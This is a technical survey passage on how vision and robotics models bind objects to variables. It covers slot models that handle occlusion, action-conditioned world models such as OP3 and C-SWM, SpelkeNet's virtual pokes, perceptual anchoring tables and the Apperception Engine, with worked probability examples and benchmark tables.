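Freezing a slot preserves the object's appearance but also freezes its position, which is wrong if the object moves while out of sight. *iSEE* (Paudel, Chhatkuli and colleagues, 2026) treats appearance and position separately. The model compares a slot's attention with the highest attention that slot has had earlier in the video. If attention near the object's last position drops far enough, the model freezes the appearance part of the slot. It unfreezes that part only when attention somewhere in the frame rises above a second, higher threshold, so a brief glimpse of a corner is not enough.

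Meanwhile, the model keeps updating the object's estimated position by following whatever now occupies the place where the object was last visible. If a cone covers a ball and slides away with it, the estimate moves with the cone. This component learns without labels, using only where the object reappears. Paudel and colleagues trace the idea to the psychologist James Gibson, who argued that people learn from reappearances to distinguish going out of sight from going out of existence.

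The model was tested on LA-CATER, computer-generated scenes in which cones cover a target object and may carry it. With a fixed camera, the model returned the object to its original slot after 86% of occlusions, compared with 32% for SlotContrast. It scored 4.1 points below a tracker trained on labelled boxes and identities at locating the object while it was hidden. Prediction seemed dispensable on YouTube-VIS, but it is essential here because the model has nothing to match until the object reappears.

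### Objects that leave and return

It is unclear whether a model should keep a slot for an object that leaves the camera's view, because the object may never come back. In one OVIS video, Temporal Slot Activation gives an animal its old slot when it returns after several frames out of view. But the model has a fixed number of slots, 22 in that test, and holding one for every departed object would eventually leave none for new arrivals. Methods that remove surplus slots, such as MetaSlot, instead discard a hidden object's slot, along with its record of the object. They judge a slot by the current frame, where a hidden object looks the same as one that was never there.

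Sminchisescu distinguishes keeping a variable on an object within one stretch of video from remembering the object across separate encounters. He considers the first partly achieved and lists the second as a future extension. A model with a long context window can retrieve a frame from an hour ago only while that frame is still in its input, whereas memory must last after the frame is gone. The two video models that motivate his proposal process one clip at a time and keep nothing between encounters. A robot built on them could track A through a task but could not carry out the instruction "put A back where it was" the next morning.

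In one proposed test, an object appears, goes away for longer and longer periods while other things happen, and returns looking different or seen from a new viewpoint. The experimenters would measure how often the system recovers the object's identity, and whether it revises its earlier conclusion or silently replaces it when it meets contradictory evidence. Under this proposal, the system should also keep alternative hypotheses when the evidence doesn't decide between them. For example, if someone carries a red block out of the room and brings back an identical one, no camera image can show whether it is the original.

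## Using actions to tell objects apart

A robot can answer some questions about objects that can't be answered by watching alone, because it can cause the movement it needs to see. Suppose its camera shows its dark arm resting on a dark towel. In the still image they look like a single shape, so a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to their being one object and 0.3 to their being two. Then the robot moves its arm, and the towel stays where it is. This outcome would have a probability of, say, 0.05 if they were one object and 0.8 if they were two.

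Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the probability of the outcome in that case and rescales the results to add up to 1. The products are 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035 for one object and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for two, so the probability of two objects rises to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.035) = 0.87. A second movement with the same outcome would raise it to 0.99.

In this approach, the model learns from **interactive feedback**, the difference between what it predicted an action would do and what the camera then records. OP3, a block-stacking model that Veerapaneni and colleagues published in 2019, uses this feedback to fill its entity variables. They described variable binding as an inference problem, in which the model treats the entity variables as latent and infers the posterior over their contents from a series of images and actions.

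### Entity variables and shared functions

OP3 has K entity variables, H₁ to H_K, each a vector of 128 numbers. It assumes that the previous entities and the robot's last action a determine the probabilities of the current entities, which in turn produce the image x:

p(x, H | a) = p(H⁰) × ∏ p(Hᵗ | Hᵗ⁻¹, aᵗ⁻¹) × ∏ p(xᵗ | Hᵗ).

The superscripts index time steps. The last factor is the observation model, which applies the same function to each entity to produce an image and a mask, as IODINE's decoder does. Veerapaneni and colleagues interpret the mask's value at each pixel as the probability that the entity is the one nearest the camera there.

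The middle factor is the dynamics model, which predicts what an action will do. For each entity k, it computes

H′ₖ = d(Hₖ, a, Σ e(Hᵢ, Hₖ)),

where the sum runs over all the other entities i. The function e estimates how one entity affects another, for example how a block on the table stops a falling one. The function d combines these effects with the entity's own state and the action. Inside d, one small network calculates what the action would do to the entity, and another calculates a weight between 0 and 1 for how strongly the action applies to it. When the robot drops the red block, the weight should be near 1 for the red block's variable and near 0 for the others.

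The network applies the same function d to every entity and the same function e to every pair of entities. Veerapaneni and colleagues call this the **entity abstraction**. Going from five blocks to nine raises the number of ordered pairs from 20 to 72 but requires no extra weights.

### Interactive inference

OP3 binds its variables in a loop.

1. It starts each variable from a noisy first guess, because variables that start equal would stay equal.
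2. It decodes the variables, compares the result with the first image, and uses the gradients of the evidence lower bound to correct each variable. It does this four times.
3. It applies the dynamics model to the corrected variables and the robot's action, which gives a predicted state for each one.
4. It compares the prediction with the next image and corrects the variables again, this time in two rounds.
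5. It returns to step 3 for the next action.

In step 4, the objective for one moment is

log p(xᵗ | Hᵗ) − KL(corrected estimate ‖ predicted estimate).

This is the evidence lower bound again, except that the model's own prediction replaces the fixed prior IODINE uses for still images. The procedure is a learned form of filtering, with the action as an input to the prediction step. Each variable's prediction is the starting point for its own next correction, so information about an object tends to stay in the same variable.

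The arm and towel calculation is an idealisation, because OP3 does not keep a list of hypotheses with probabilities such as 0.7 and 0.3. Suppose one variable covers both the arm and the towel. If the dynamics model predicts that the whole dark region moves with the arm, it will be wrong about the towel, and if it predicts that the region stays still, it will be wrong about the arm. The gradients then favour letting another variable explain the badly predicted pixels. One variable could in principle store separate positions for the arm and the towel, but the shared dynamics function would have to learn a special rule for that combination.

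### Building towers

The first test comes from work on O2P2, an earlier object-based model. A physics simulator raises a block above a surface and drops it, and the model has to predict the image once everything has settled. Veerapaneni and colleagues gave OP3 seven entity variables and trained it on 60,000 sets of before-and-after images, each showing one to five blocks. They did not train it to stack blocks.

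At test time, OP3 received an image of a finished structure, such as a bridge or a pyramid, with up to nine blocks. To choose each drop, it sampled 1,000 possible actions, predicted their outcomes, kept the best 10%, and sampled again around those. It scored each outcome by matching entities inferred from the goal image with the closest predicted entities, so it didn't matter which variable held which block.

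OP3 built 82% of the structures correctly. O2P2 built 76%, although it received the true outline of every block. SAVP, a leading video prediction model that does not represent entities separately, built 24%.

Veerapaneni and colleagues also tested three changes to the method. A version with one vector for the whole scene built no structures correctly, and neither did a version with different weights for each variable, which failed to converge in training. When they kept the trained OP3 model but scored outcomes by comparing whole images instead of matching entities, accuracy fell to 5%, below SAVP's 24%. Much of OP3's lead therefore comes from comparing the plan with the goal object by object.

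These runs support the entity abstraction, but they provide little evidence about interactive feedback. In this task, OP3 binds its variables from a single still image, and the action appears only as a raised block in that image. The blocks also have plain colours, which are often enough to tell them apart.

In the second test, the blocks were already on the table, and each action consisted of a pick location and a drop location. A random pick location hits a block about 2% of the time. The chance of three successful picks in a row is therefore 0.02³, or eight in a million, so a planner that samples locations at random will miss the blocks with nearly all its samples.

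OP3's dynamics model offers a way around this. The planner samples many pick locations, looks up how strongly the model attends to a given variable for each one, and averages the locations using those attention values as weights. For example, if locations 2, 3 and 8 along one axis have weights of 0.8, 0.8 and 0, the average is 2.5, which is on the block. The planner can then choose "entity 3" instead of a pair of coordinates. The table gives the share of blocks that ended up in the right place.

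| Blocks in the goal | SAVP | OP3, choosing coordinates | OP3, choosing an entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 73% | 91% |
| 2 | 28% | 55% | 80% |
| 3 | 28% | 41% | 55% |

The training scenes in this test contained only two blocks, which may partly explain the drop at three. The pointers are also the clearest way that actions contribute to binding in OP3. The model learned from recorded pick locations which commands affect which variable, and it could not have learned this from video without commands. If a person could attach the name A to entity 3, the robot could use the pointer to find where to grip. The person would still have to find out which variable holds the intended block, because the numbering can change from one scene to the next.

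### Acting compared with watching

The main evidence for interactive feedback comes from videos of a real robot arm moving cloths and other objects that bend or have several parts. Veerapaneni and colleagues compared OP3 with IODINE, which they ran on each frame separately. On the first frame, both models grouped pixels by colour, and OP3 put the towel, the arm and the dark edges of a container together. After the arm moved, OP3 separated the arm, the object and the background, while IODINE still grouped mostly by colour.

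This comparison uses example images, without a score over many videos. Unlike the other model, IODINE also had no earlier frames, dynamics model or actions, and any of these could explain the difference. The three additional runs removed shared weights, separate entities and entity-by-entity scoring, but none removed the actions while keeping the motion. The experiments therefore don't separate the effect of knowing the robot's actions from the effect of watching things move.

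In the arm and towel example, knowing the action makes no difference. Suppose a viewer doesn't know that the robot has sent a command, and thinks the arm had a 50% chance of moving under either reading. This halves both likelihoods, to 0.025 and 0.4, so the probability of two objects is still 0.87. Knowing about a command adds evidence only if it changes the odds between the readings. For example, if the robot pulls on the upper of two blocks and the stack stays still, the robot learns that something is holding the block down, while a viewer who doesn't know about the pull learns nothing.

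A robot can also learn more by choosing which action to take. Suppose the two stacked blocks are equally likely to be glued or loose. If the robot slides the lower block gently, the probability that the upper one moves with it is perhaps 0.95 if they are glued and 0.9 if friction holds them. Seeing it move raises the probability that they are glued only from 0.50 to 0.51. If the robot lifts the upper block instead, the probability that the lower one stays down is 0.02 if they are glued and 0.98 if they are loose. Seeing it stay down makes the blocks 98% likely to be loose. OP3 does not choose actions for this purpose. The actions in the robot videos were fixed in advance, and when OP3 plans, it chooses actions that bring the scene closer to the goal.

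A direct test would be to train the same model on the same videos with the true commands, with no commands, and with commands shuffled between videos, then measure how well each version separates the objects.

### Three other uses of actions

Three models from the same year give actions quite different jobs, and comparing them helps with the question that the OP3 experiments leave open.

*COBRA* (Watters, Matthey and colleagues, 2019) placed an agent in a flat world of coloured shapes, which it could move by clicking on one and then clicking in a direction. Each shape covers about 1.7% of the image, so random clicks rarely move anything. The agent therefore trained two networks against each other. One predicted the effect of a click on each slot, and the other looked for clicks whose effects the first predicted badly. Clicks on empty space change nothing, so their effects are easy to predict,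 and the second network learned to click on objects without being told where they were.

This curiosity improves the data but doesn't change how COBRA divides a scene into objects, because its slots come from MONet, which Watters and colleagues trained beforehand on still images and then froze. If MONet had put two shapes in one slot, clicking on them would not have corrected the error. The network that predicts the effect of clicks also handles each slot separately, so it can't represent one block pushing another.

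After exploring, COBRA learned most of its tasks in 100 to 1,000 rewarded steps. A standard learning algorithm needed 1 million to 100 million, even when given COBRA's vision module and its tendency to click on objects. The difference seems to come largely from planning with a learned model of the world, because the standard algorithm had the same slots.

*Unsupervised Learning of Object Keypoints for Perception and Control* (Kulkarni, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) showed that motion alone can locate objects. Its network, Transporter, takes two video frames and has to rebuild the second from the first. It may only erase the features around a few chosen points in the first frame and paste in the features around the matching points in the second, so it has to put its points on whatever moved. The network receives no actions at this stage, although a randomly acting player generated the video.

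After the points have been found without using actions, the agent learns how well it can move each one up, down, left and right. It then looks for the point with the largest average gap between the best and the worst action. In Atari games this is usually the player's own character. Several points may move on the screen, but only one responds reliably to the controls, and the agent could not identify it from video alone. Exploration also becomes easier when the agent chooses which point to move and in which direction. A sequence of 100 moves with 18 choices each allows 18¹⁰⁰ possibilities, whereas choosing one of five points and one of four directions every 20 moves allows 20⁵, or 3.2 million. However, a point is not a full entity variable, because it gives the object's location but not its outline.

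The third model, C-SWM, gets the most help from actions. In *Contrastive Learning of Structured World Models*, Kipf, van der Pol and Welling (2019) gave the network a separate action for each slot. In a grid world with five objects, one slot receives "move left" and the other four receive zeros. Training pushes each slot's predicted state towards its actual next state and the states of unrelated scenes apart.

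This setup determines which object goes in which slot. Suppose the red block is at position 2 and the blue one at 7, and slot 1 receives "one step right" as the red block moves to 3. If slot 1 holds the red block, the model predicts positions 3 and 7, and the error is zero. If slot 1 holds the blue block, the model predicts 8 for the blue block and 2 for the red one. They are actually at 7 and 3, so the mean squared error is 1. Each slot therefore has to hold the block whose commands it receives, which means the experimenters have supplied part of the binding through the actions.

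In these grid worlds, C-SWM's predicted state after ten steps was the closest match to the true one in 99.9% of cases, compared with 24.1% for a version without separate slots and 6.5% for a model trained to reconstruct images. Kipf and colleagues also found that the network identified the same objects consistently across training runs in the grid worlds, where each action affects one object. The results varied between runs on Atari games, where every slot received a copy of the same action, and on a simulation of three orbiting bodies, which has no actions.

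That pattern fits the idea that actions help to identify objects, but the comparison isn't controlled. The Atari games also contain objects that look alike, and C-SWM can't tell identical objects apart because its encoder finds each one by its appearance. In Pong, C-SWM predicted best with a single slot.

| Model | How it separates objects | What actions do | Can later images correct a binding? |
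|---|---|---|---|
| OP3 | Repeated correction of all variables | Help predict each variable's next state | Yes |
| COBRA | MONet, trained on still images and frozen | Supply useful examples of movement | No |
| Transporter | Motion between two frames | Identify the point that the agent controls | No |
| C-SWM | One detector per slot | Arrive already assigned to slots | No |

The last column follows the comparison by Veerapaneni and colleagues. They count this ability as an advantage of OP3 because objects can disappear behind others and a single image may not be enough to separate them.

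### Imagined pushes

A model that has learned how things move can predict what a push would do without pushing anything. *Discovering and using Spelke segments* (Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues, 2025) uses such predictions to find objects in photographs. Following Spelke's standard of cohesion, it defines a segment as a set of pixels that move together when something pushes them.

SpelkeNet is a transformer with 7 billion weights that learned from video to predict optical flow. To find the object at a given point, the experimenters insert a small imagined movement there, called a virtual poke, and the model predicts how the rest of the picture would move. They specify that the camera is still, since otherwise the model could predict the motion that a turning camera would produce. They repeat this for eight directions, randomly sampling three predictions for each.

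For every pixel u, they then average the product of the poke f and the predicted movement E(u):

score(u) = average of f · E(u) over all the pokes.

Suppose the robot pokes the red block one unit to the right and then one unit upwards. A pixel elsewhere on the block might move 0.9 to the right and then 0.8 upwards, for a score of (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85. A pixel on the table might move 0.1 the first time and not at all the second, for a score of 0.05. A threshold between these scores separates the block's pixels from the table's.

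Averaging over several completions matters because a poke can have more than one plausible result. If someone pulls a person's hand, the hand may move alone or the whole person may move with it. An earlier method that always produced one answer blended such outcomes into a blurred movement and often merged neighbouring objects.

Venkatesh and colleagues tested the segments on SpelkeBench, a set of 500 photographs with outlines only around things that can move as a unit. Given a point on each object, SpelkeNet produced segments whose average overlap with the true ones was 68.1%. SAM 2, a segmentation model trained on human-drawn masks, reached 62.3%, and the best result from DINO features was 49.9%. SAM 2 tended to segment printed logos or patches of skin as separate objects, and DINO tended to merge neighbouring objects of the same kind.

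When the models were given no starting point, the ranking reversed: SAM 2 scored 68%, and SpelkeNet, which had to choose its own places to poke, scored 57%. But SAM 2 produced many more segments than there were objects, and on a measure that also penalises surplus segments, it scored 0.17 against SpelkeNet's 0.38. A robot faces this harder version of the task, in which nobody marks the objects for it.

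The benchmark uses SpelkeNet's definition of an object, while SAM 2 was trained for a different one, so the definition partly accounts for SpelkeNet's lead. In a second test that depends less on the definition, Venkatesh and colleagues used the segments to move objects in photographs, then compared each edited object with a photograph of the real result. With the best editing program, the overlap was 0.78 for SpelkeNet's segments and 0.63 for SAM's. SpelkeNet's segments also did better with three other programs.

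A poke can pick out several objects at once. When Venkatesh and colleagues poked the bottom of a stack, the segment included everything resting on it. Poking the bottom of the two stacked blocks would return the whole tower, whether the blocks were loose or glued. A real poke to the top block could show whether they are glued, but a model predicting the result from a photograph can only go by what usually happens to stacks that look like this one, because the photograph doesn't show the glue.

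SpelkeNet, the model that defines objects most directly by how they respond to action, learned those responses by watching video. Its training sequences contained images, camera movement and optical flow, with no record of forces or commands. This weakens the case that a learner must act to discover objects, although much of the video showed people and robots acting on things.

### Planning with objects

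Researchers have since tried to extend what OP3 could do with its variables. Van Bergen, Hübotter and Lanillos (2024) point out in *Object-centric proto-symbolic behavioural reasoning from pixels* that OP3 can only pick things up and put them down, and that it needs an image of the finished scene as its goal, which an instruction like "put A on B" doesn't provide.

Van Bergen and colleagues' own model acts by applying forces at places in the image. For each slot, it infers the object's state and the action the object received, so it doesn't need someone to assign actions to slots, as C-SWM does. It also learns conditional rules, such as moving the squares left if the scene contains a heart and right otherwise. A network applies the same operation to every slot, together with a summary of all the slots, to produce the state each object should reach. The model has worked only in simulated scenes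 of simple shapes, and van Bergen and colleagues did not deal with collisions.

Most planners from 2026 keep the goal image but search for actions more efficiently or learn better slots. *Slot-MPC* (2026) replaces sampling with gradients. Its dynamics model is differentiable, so the planner can start from a candidate action sequence and adjust it to reduce the distance between the predicted slots and the goal's slots.

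In *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026) tested whether better binding leads to better planning. They saved the slot model SlotContrast at several stages of its training, trained the same kind of planner on each version, and tested the planners on PushT, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target position. Planning success rose as the slots separated the objects better (a correlation of 0.96), then levelled off once separation was good. On a task with a single cube, it levelled off early.

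The correlation comes from successive stages of one encoder, so other properties that improve with training may account for some of it. A second comparison supports the same conclusion. Planning with VideoSAUR, whose slots split the objects and mixed them with the background, succeeded 74.7% of the time, compared with 84.7% for SlotContrast. VideoSAUR reached 85.3% only when the planner also received the agent's own position and trained with some slots hidden. The position signal barely helped SlotContrast, which suggests that the extra inputs were making up for VideoSAUR's poor slots.

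Representing objects separately mattered less for coping with changes to them. When Nazirjonov and colleagues altered the objects' appearance, the slot planner's performance fell the least, but DINO-WM, which plans with DINOv2's patch features and has no slots, did almost as well. LeWM, which learns a single vector for the whole scene from pixels, lost most of its performance. The pretrained features therefore seem to account for most of the robustness. All the planners failed when the objects changed shape, because a different shape responds differently to a push.

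In these planners, the slots are already fixed when the model learns about actions. *GOLeWM* (Donninelli and Panizon, 2026) instead trains the slots and the action model together, without reconstructing images or using pretrained features. It learns to predict how its own representation of the scene will change after an action. The network could meet this objective alone by giving every image the same representation and predicting no change. To prevent this, the model computes a vector for each scene from all the slots, and a penalty keeps the vectors of different scenes spread out. A second objective encourages each slot to attend to similar content in every image.

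The table shows how often each method reached its goal in four simulated tasks: crossing between two rooms, moving a jointed arm to a target pose, pushing the T-shaped block, and moving a cube with a robot arm. Sub-JEPA is a variant of LeWM. In the second row, the same GOLeWM model plans with its scene vector instead of its slots.

| Method | Rooms | Arm pose | T-shaped block | Cube | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
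| GOLeWM, planning with slots | 99.8 | 83.6 | 96.1 | 92.0 | 92.9 |
| GOLeWM, planning with one vector | 89.8 | 83.0 | 88.1 | 71.3 | 83.1 |
| Slots trained by reconstruction | 99.8 | 84.7 | 81.0 | 63.9 | 82.3 |
| Sub-JEPA | 95.0 | 84.0 | 89.0 | 76.3 | 86.1 |
| DINO-WM | 100.0 | 79.0 | 74.0 | 86.0 | 84.8 |
| LeWM | 84.3 | 82.7 | 84.7 | 67.3 | 79.8 |

The third row is relevant to the question that OP3 left open. In that version, the slots learned from reconstructing images and from the objective about similar content, but not from errors in predicting the effects of actions. GOLeWM's slots did learn from those errors. The two versions did about equally well on the first two tasks, but GOLeWM was 15 points ahead on the T-shaped block and 28 points ahead on the cube, where the agent has to move an object. This is some evidence that learning what actions do produces more useful slots than learning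 to redraw the scene. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the actions, because GOLeWM also has the extra penalty and Donninelli and Panizon did not train a version that predicted the same videos without the commands.

GOLeWM's slots are also more limited than entity variables. Each slot starts from its own learned vector and keeps the same role in every scene, and the planner compares the current slot 2 with slot 2 in the goal image. This works because the same few things appear every time, and the model needs only two to four slots. A slot that always holds the cube could not serve as a variable A that refers to a different object. A slot may also cover only part of its object. In three training runs on the T-shaped block, the slot that followed the block sometimes covered most of it and sometimes only a small patch.

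## Systems that keep an explicit table of objects

With learned slots, you can't tell from the numbers which slot holds the red block, or whether that slot holds the whole block. An older family of systems avoids this problem by storing variables as symbols in an ordinary program, which keeps a table with one row per object. Perception only has to fill in the rows. The row for a variable A might give the object's type (block), its position, its size and when it was last seen. The program can copy, compare or reassign A exactly, without training. The hard part is keeping A's row matched to the right block.

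### Perceptual anchoring

Roboticists call this task **perceptual anchoring**. An anchor is a record that links a symbol, such as A, to sensor data from the physical object the symbol stands for. *Maintaining a Reliable World Model using Action-aware Perceptual Anchoring* (Liang, Choi and Kwok, 2021) describes a version that also uses knowledge of actions. A detector, which is a network trained on labelled images, draws a box around each object in the camera image and identifies the object's type. The system then updates its table in four steps.

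1. If the camera has moved, it shifts all the stored positions to compensate.
2. It pairs stored objects with new boxes using the Hungarian algorithm. A pair costs more the further apart the two are in position and size, and a factor in the cost penalises a mismatch of type.
3. It accepts the pairs whose cost is below a threshold and updates those rows.
4. It keeps an unpaired object if a detected object overlaps its stored position, since it is probably hidden, or if that position is now outside the camera's view.

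The system uses the robot's actions to track hidden objects as they move. If the robot inserts a plug into a case, the system adds the fact attached(plug, case). When the robot picks up the case, the system adds attached(case, hand). The plug's stored position then follows the hand, even if the camera can see neither the plug nor the case.

Every row also has a confidence value, which starts at 0 and rises by a fixed step each time the system finds the object again. If an object disappears before its confidence reaches a threshold, the system lowers the confidence and then deletes the row, treating the detection as a mistake. On a real robot arm, Liang and colleagues set the step to 0.05 and the threshold to 0.5, so the system had to find an object ten more times for it to reach the threshold.

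They tested the system on 1,371 videos from LA-CATER, in which cones cover a small ball and may carry it away. OPNet is a recurrent network trained on such scenes. The table gives the average overlap between the predicted and true boxes.

| Situation of the ball | OPNet (%) | Anchoring (%) | Anchoring, given true boxes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 89.0 | 88.7 | 99.4 |
| Behind another object | 80.2 | 82.2 | 90.5 |
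| Under a cone | 77.1 | 80.8 | 93.9 |
| Carried by a cone | 56.0 | 68.3 | 82.5 |
| All frames | 82.4 | 84.7 | 96.3 |

The gain is largest for carried balls, as expected, but the comparison gives anchoring an advantage. The anchoring system received the dataset's action labels, which mark when a cone closes over an object, while OPNet had to infer this from the boxes. A robot has this information about its own actions but not about those of a person working beside it.

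Most of the remaining errors occurred when the ball moved while hidden and not attached to anything, which the system's rules treat as impossible. Others occurred when the ball jumped a long way between frames and the system treated it as a new object. Raising the matching threshold fixed the errors from jumps but also let the system match rows to false detections.

Liang and colleagues also used the system to help the robot arm and a person assemble a gearbox together. The detector numbers objects of one type in order of appearance, so case0 and case1 could trade names when one left the view. The anchors kept each name attached to the same object, and the robot finished the assembly, but this was a demonstration with no reported success rate.

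### Binding through a theory of the sensors

In anchoring, a programmer writes the rules about how objects behave. The Apperception Engine, developed by Richard Evans, searches for the rules itself and invents unseen objects if they make the explanation simpler. *Evaluating the Apperception Engine* (Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2020) describes its input as a list of facts for each moment, such as on(a) and off(b) for two sensors a and b. Its output is a theory, made up mainly of starting facts, rules for how facts change, and constraints on which facts can hold together. The rules use variables instead of the names of particular objects. A theory explains the input if running it forward reproduces every reading.

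Many theories fit any set of readings, and the engine chooses the smallest it can find. Suppose sensor a repeats the pattern off, on, on, while sensor b repeats on, off, on. In one theory, each sensor cycles through three hidden states, which takes 16 elements to write down. Another theory adds an unobserved third sensor, c, and arranges the three in a ring, where each sensor takes on the previous reading of the sensor before it. This theory takes 12 elements, so the engine chooses it over the first.

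A theory must also satisfy four "unity conditions", which Evans based on Kant's account of how a mind combines sensations. Binding comes from the spatial unity condition, which requires that a chain of relations connect every pair of objects at every moment.

The binding test used a ring of 11 cells that turn on and off according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. Eleven light sensors each detect whether one cell is on. Two touch sensors each read 3 while their cell is on, then count down to 0 after it turns off. The engine is not given the cell layout or the sensor positions, and it has no relation that could link one sensor directly to another, so it must connect the sensors by placing them in cells and connecting the cells. A typical chain runs from light sensor 1 to cell 1, cell 2, cell 3 and touch sensor 1. Light sensor 3 is also placed in cell 3, so in the theory its readings and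 those of touch sensor 1 are two aspects of the same object.

The engine solved 17 of 20 such tasks. A task counted as solved only if the engine correctly predicted all 13 sensor readings at the next step, which guessing would achieve about three times in 100,000. The engine needed an average of 2.4 hours and 1 gigabyte of memory per task, although the input averaged 266 bits, or about 33 bytes.

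The unseen objects were eleven cells, already in the engine's starting vocabulary along with relations for placing sensors in cells and a relation between cells. The engine had to work out which cell each sensor belonged in, but not that the cells existed. Evans and colleagues did not run the binding tasks without the spatial condition, or with neural networks for comparison. In other domains, dropping the condition had little effect. For example, accuracy on the plain cell patterns fell from 97.3% to 95.7%. The claim that spatial unity produces the binding therefore rests more on the logical argument, which is sound for this vocabulary, than on an experiment.

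### Learning to see and to explain in one search

The sensor readings in those tests were already written as facts, but *Apperception*, a later paper on the engine, starts from noisy images of Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a man pushes blocks around a grid. The input is a sequence of 17 black-and-white images of 20 × 20 pixels, each paired with the man's next move. The program cuts each image into 16 squares, and a small neural network labels each square as empty or as containing a thing of type 1 or type 2.

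The weights and activities of this binary network are all 0 or 1. A unit switches on if at least half of its inputs equal their weights. With inputs 1, 0, 1, 1 and weights 1, 1, 1, 0, two of the four match, so the unit switches on. The network can be written as logical statements with the weights as unknowns. Finding the weights and the rules then becomes a single satisfiability problem, which means finding true or false values that make all the statements true at once. The solver looks for the best solution overall, favoring short theories and networks that don't put too many squares in the same class. Without the second preference, the network could label every square empty and leave nothing to explain.

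The network labels an object's type but doesn't identify the individual object. If it finds a thing of type 2 in a square and the game has two blocks, the program records only "block 1 or block 2 is here". The theory must determine which one it is. Each block must be in exactly one square, a block stays where it is unless a rule moves it, and the learned rules move a block only when the man pushes it. If block 1 was on the left and the man didn't push it, the thing on the left in the next image must be block 1. Exchanging the two names throughout the sequence would give an equally good theory, but this doesn't matter because each name refers to the same block from the first image to the last.

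From this one carefully chosen sequence, the engine found rules that are correct for Sokoban grids of any size with any number of blocks. A neural network trained on up to 10,000 examples plateaued below full accuracy. But the engine took 48 hours and 5 gigabytes of memory for the 17 tiny images. It can't express rules with exceptions or random outcomes, and it can only approximate continuous change. The designers also fixed the size of the squares and assumed that every object fits exactly inside one, which isn't true when a real block slides halfway across a line.

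### Identity records that can be corrected

Two systems from 2026 use existing detectors and other vision models unchanged and focus on managing the object records. *Dynamics-Claw* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds an external memory to a vision-language model that answers questions about first-person video. In one example, someone puts a cable in a pouch and carries the pouch from a desk to a shelf, and the model must say where the cable is.

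The system first links the detector's boxes into short tracks. A confirmed track that matches no known object opens a new record with a permanent identity. When an object turns up in a new place, the system compares cropped images of it with the objects already on record. It confirms a match if at least three clear crops have the same best match, with a similarity of at least 0.85 and a lead of at least 0.10 over the next candidate. It rejects a match if several clear crops score below 0.70, or if the two objects have appeared together in one frame. If the crops are blurred or the scores are close, it leaves the identity undecided.

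If the memory contains two red blocks and a new crop scores 0.93 against one and 0.91 against the other, the system waits for better evidence because the lead is only 0.02. But if a block is swapped for an identical one out of view, the memory has no entry for the new block, so the system will confirm a match with the old one.

The system corrects a record only by adding a new one that replaces it, and the old version stays readable. If two identities turn out to refer to the same object, it adds an alias that maps one to the other. If a hand touches something unidentified, the system stores the event with that object's identity unresolved, and a later record can fill it in. Each record includes the time at which it became available, so the system can reconstruct what it could have known at any earlier moment.

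Unlike Liang and colleagues' system, this one doesn't assume that an unseen object is still where it was. When a hand touches an object, the system keeps the stored position only as a past position. It records a new one only after six steady observations over at least a second. Until then it treats the object's resting place as unknown, although the model can still look up where the object was last seen.

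On Beyond3D, a set of 9,000 questions largely about objects that have moved and left the view, the system averaged 43.6%, and the best competing method 37.8%. In a closer comparison, the model received the same identities and perception but had to work out the current state from a map and a log of events when a question arrived, and it scored 34.6%. Keeping the state up to date in advance therefore helped, but most answers were still wrong. Chen and colleagues warn that misidentifying an object can attach an event to the wrong one, and that early mistakes can persist unless later evidence corrects them.

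*WorldRuler* (Zhai, Li et al., 2026) uses similar records to control a network that generates video for games. If a player flips a switch that opens a gate elsewhere, the program marks the gate as open. If it can't yet locate the gate, it stores the gate's description, the rule and the time, and links them to the gate when it can. The gate should then be open when it first comes into view. The program stores the state required by the rules separately from the state a vision model observes in the generated frames. If the two differ, it keeps the required state and tries to correct the following frames. A robot has to do the reverse and correct its table to match the physical objects.

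When Zhai and colleagues kept the links between records and images fixed instead of updating them, the average score for carrying out rules fell from 65.0% to 48.1%. Even the full system showed off-screen changes correctly on first appearance only 29.7% of the time.

### Letting the world keep the bindings

A table of objects must be updated constantly, and in *Lifeworld Analysis* (1997) Agre and Horswill questioned whether an agent needs one. A program can store the fact that EGG-10 is broken, but the fact is useful only while perception keeps the name EGG-10 attached to the right egg. Whenever an egg changes, the visual system has to be looking at it and update its entry in the table. Agre and Horswill cite experiments in which people preferred looking at a scene again to memorising it, and failed to notice changes made while their eyes were moving.

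Agre and Horswill's program, Toast, simulates a short-order cook in a kitchen with many eggs, pans and whisks. Its recipe says to break the egg, beat it and heat it, and mentions only "the egg", "the pan" and "the whisk". They define a binding as a mapping from the real kitchen to a simple one with a single egg, pan and whisk, which picks out one actual egg and one actual pan. Toast doesn't store this mapping in memory. In one version, the egg being cooked is whichever egg is on the counter or in the frying pan, because idle eggs stay in the refrigerator. To cook two eggs, the cook can use two workspaces and turn from one to the other, always working on the egg in front of it. Agre and Horswill prove that this completes both eggs, as long as the cook keeps working and turning.

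The same idea applies to objects that people keep for a purpose. A driver can think of a flashlight as "the flashlight I keep in the car" without giving it a name like FLASHLIGHT-13, because the habit of putting it back keeps that description linked to the same flashlight.

This works in Toast because the agent can use any egg. In "Put A on B", A is a particular block, so the robot would need a convention such as "A is the block on the left-hand tray". If someone moved the block off the tray, the robot would lose the binding, whereas a table would still hold A's last position and appearance. Agre and Horswill acknowledge that their analysis assumes people use objects in customary ways. Toast also doesn't show that an agent can work without segmentation, because the objects in its simulated kitchen already have types and states.

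### What the table gains and what it takes for granted

An explicit table makes errors traceable. Liang and colleagues could attribute a lost ball to a particular threshold or assumption, which is rarely possible with a learned slot. A table also has no fixed number of rows, so it can keep a record of an object that left the scene hours ago. To follow the instruction "put A back where it was", the system only needs to look up A's earlier position, provided it has kept matching A's row to the right block.

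The drawback is that something else must first identify the objects. When Liang and colleagues replaced the detector's boxes with the true ones, the overlap rose from 84.7% to 96.3%. Some of that gain came only from better-drawn boxes, since the score for visible balls rose too. But even the true boxes define in advance what counts as one object, which images alone leave open to several answers. The Sokoban system's designers also decided this in advance, by using a grid.

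Anchoring can represent two glued blocks well, as two rows joined by an attachment, but only if the detector draws two boxes and the system has a record of the gluing. If the detector draws one box around two loose blocks, the table has only one row, so it has no row for B in the command "put A on B". Chen and colleagues' memory has a record type for merging two identities but none for splitting one. If the upper block later slid off, an anchoring system would give one block a new row and keep the old row and its history for whichever block was closer to the old box in position and size.

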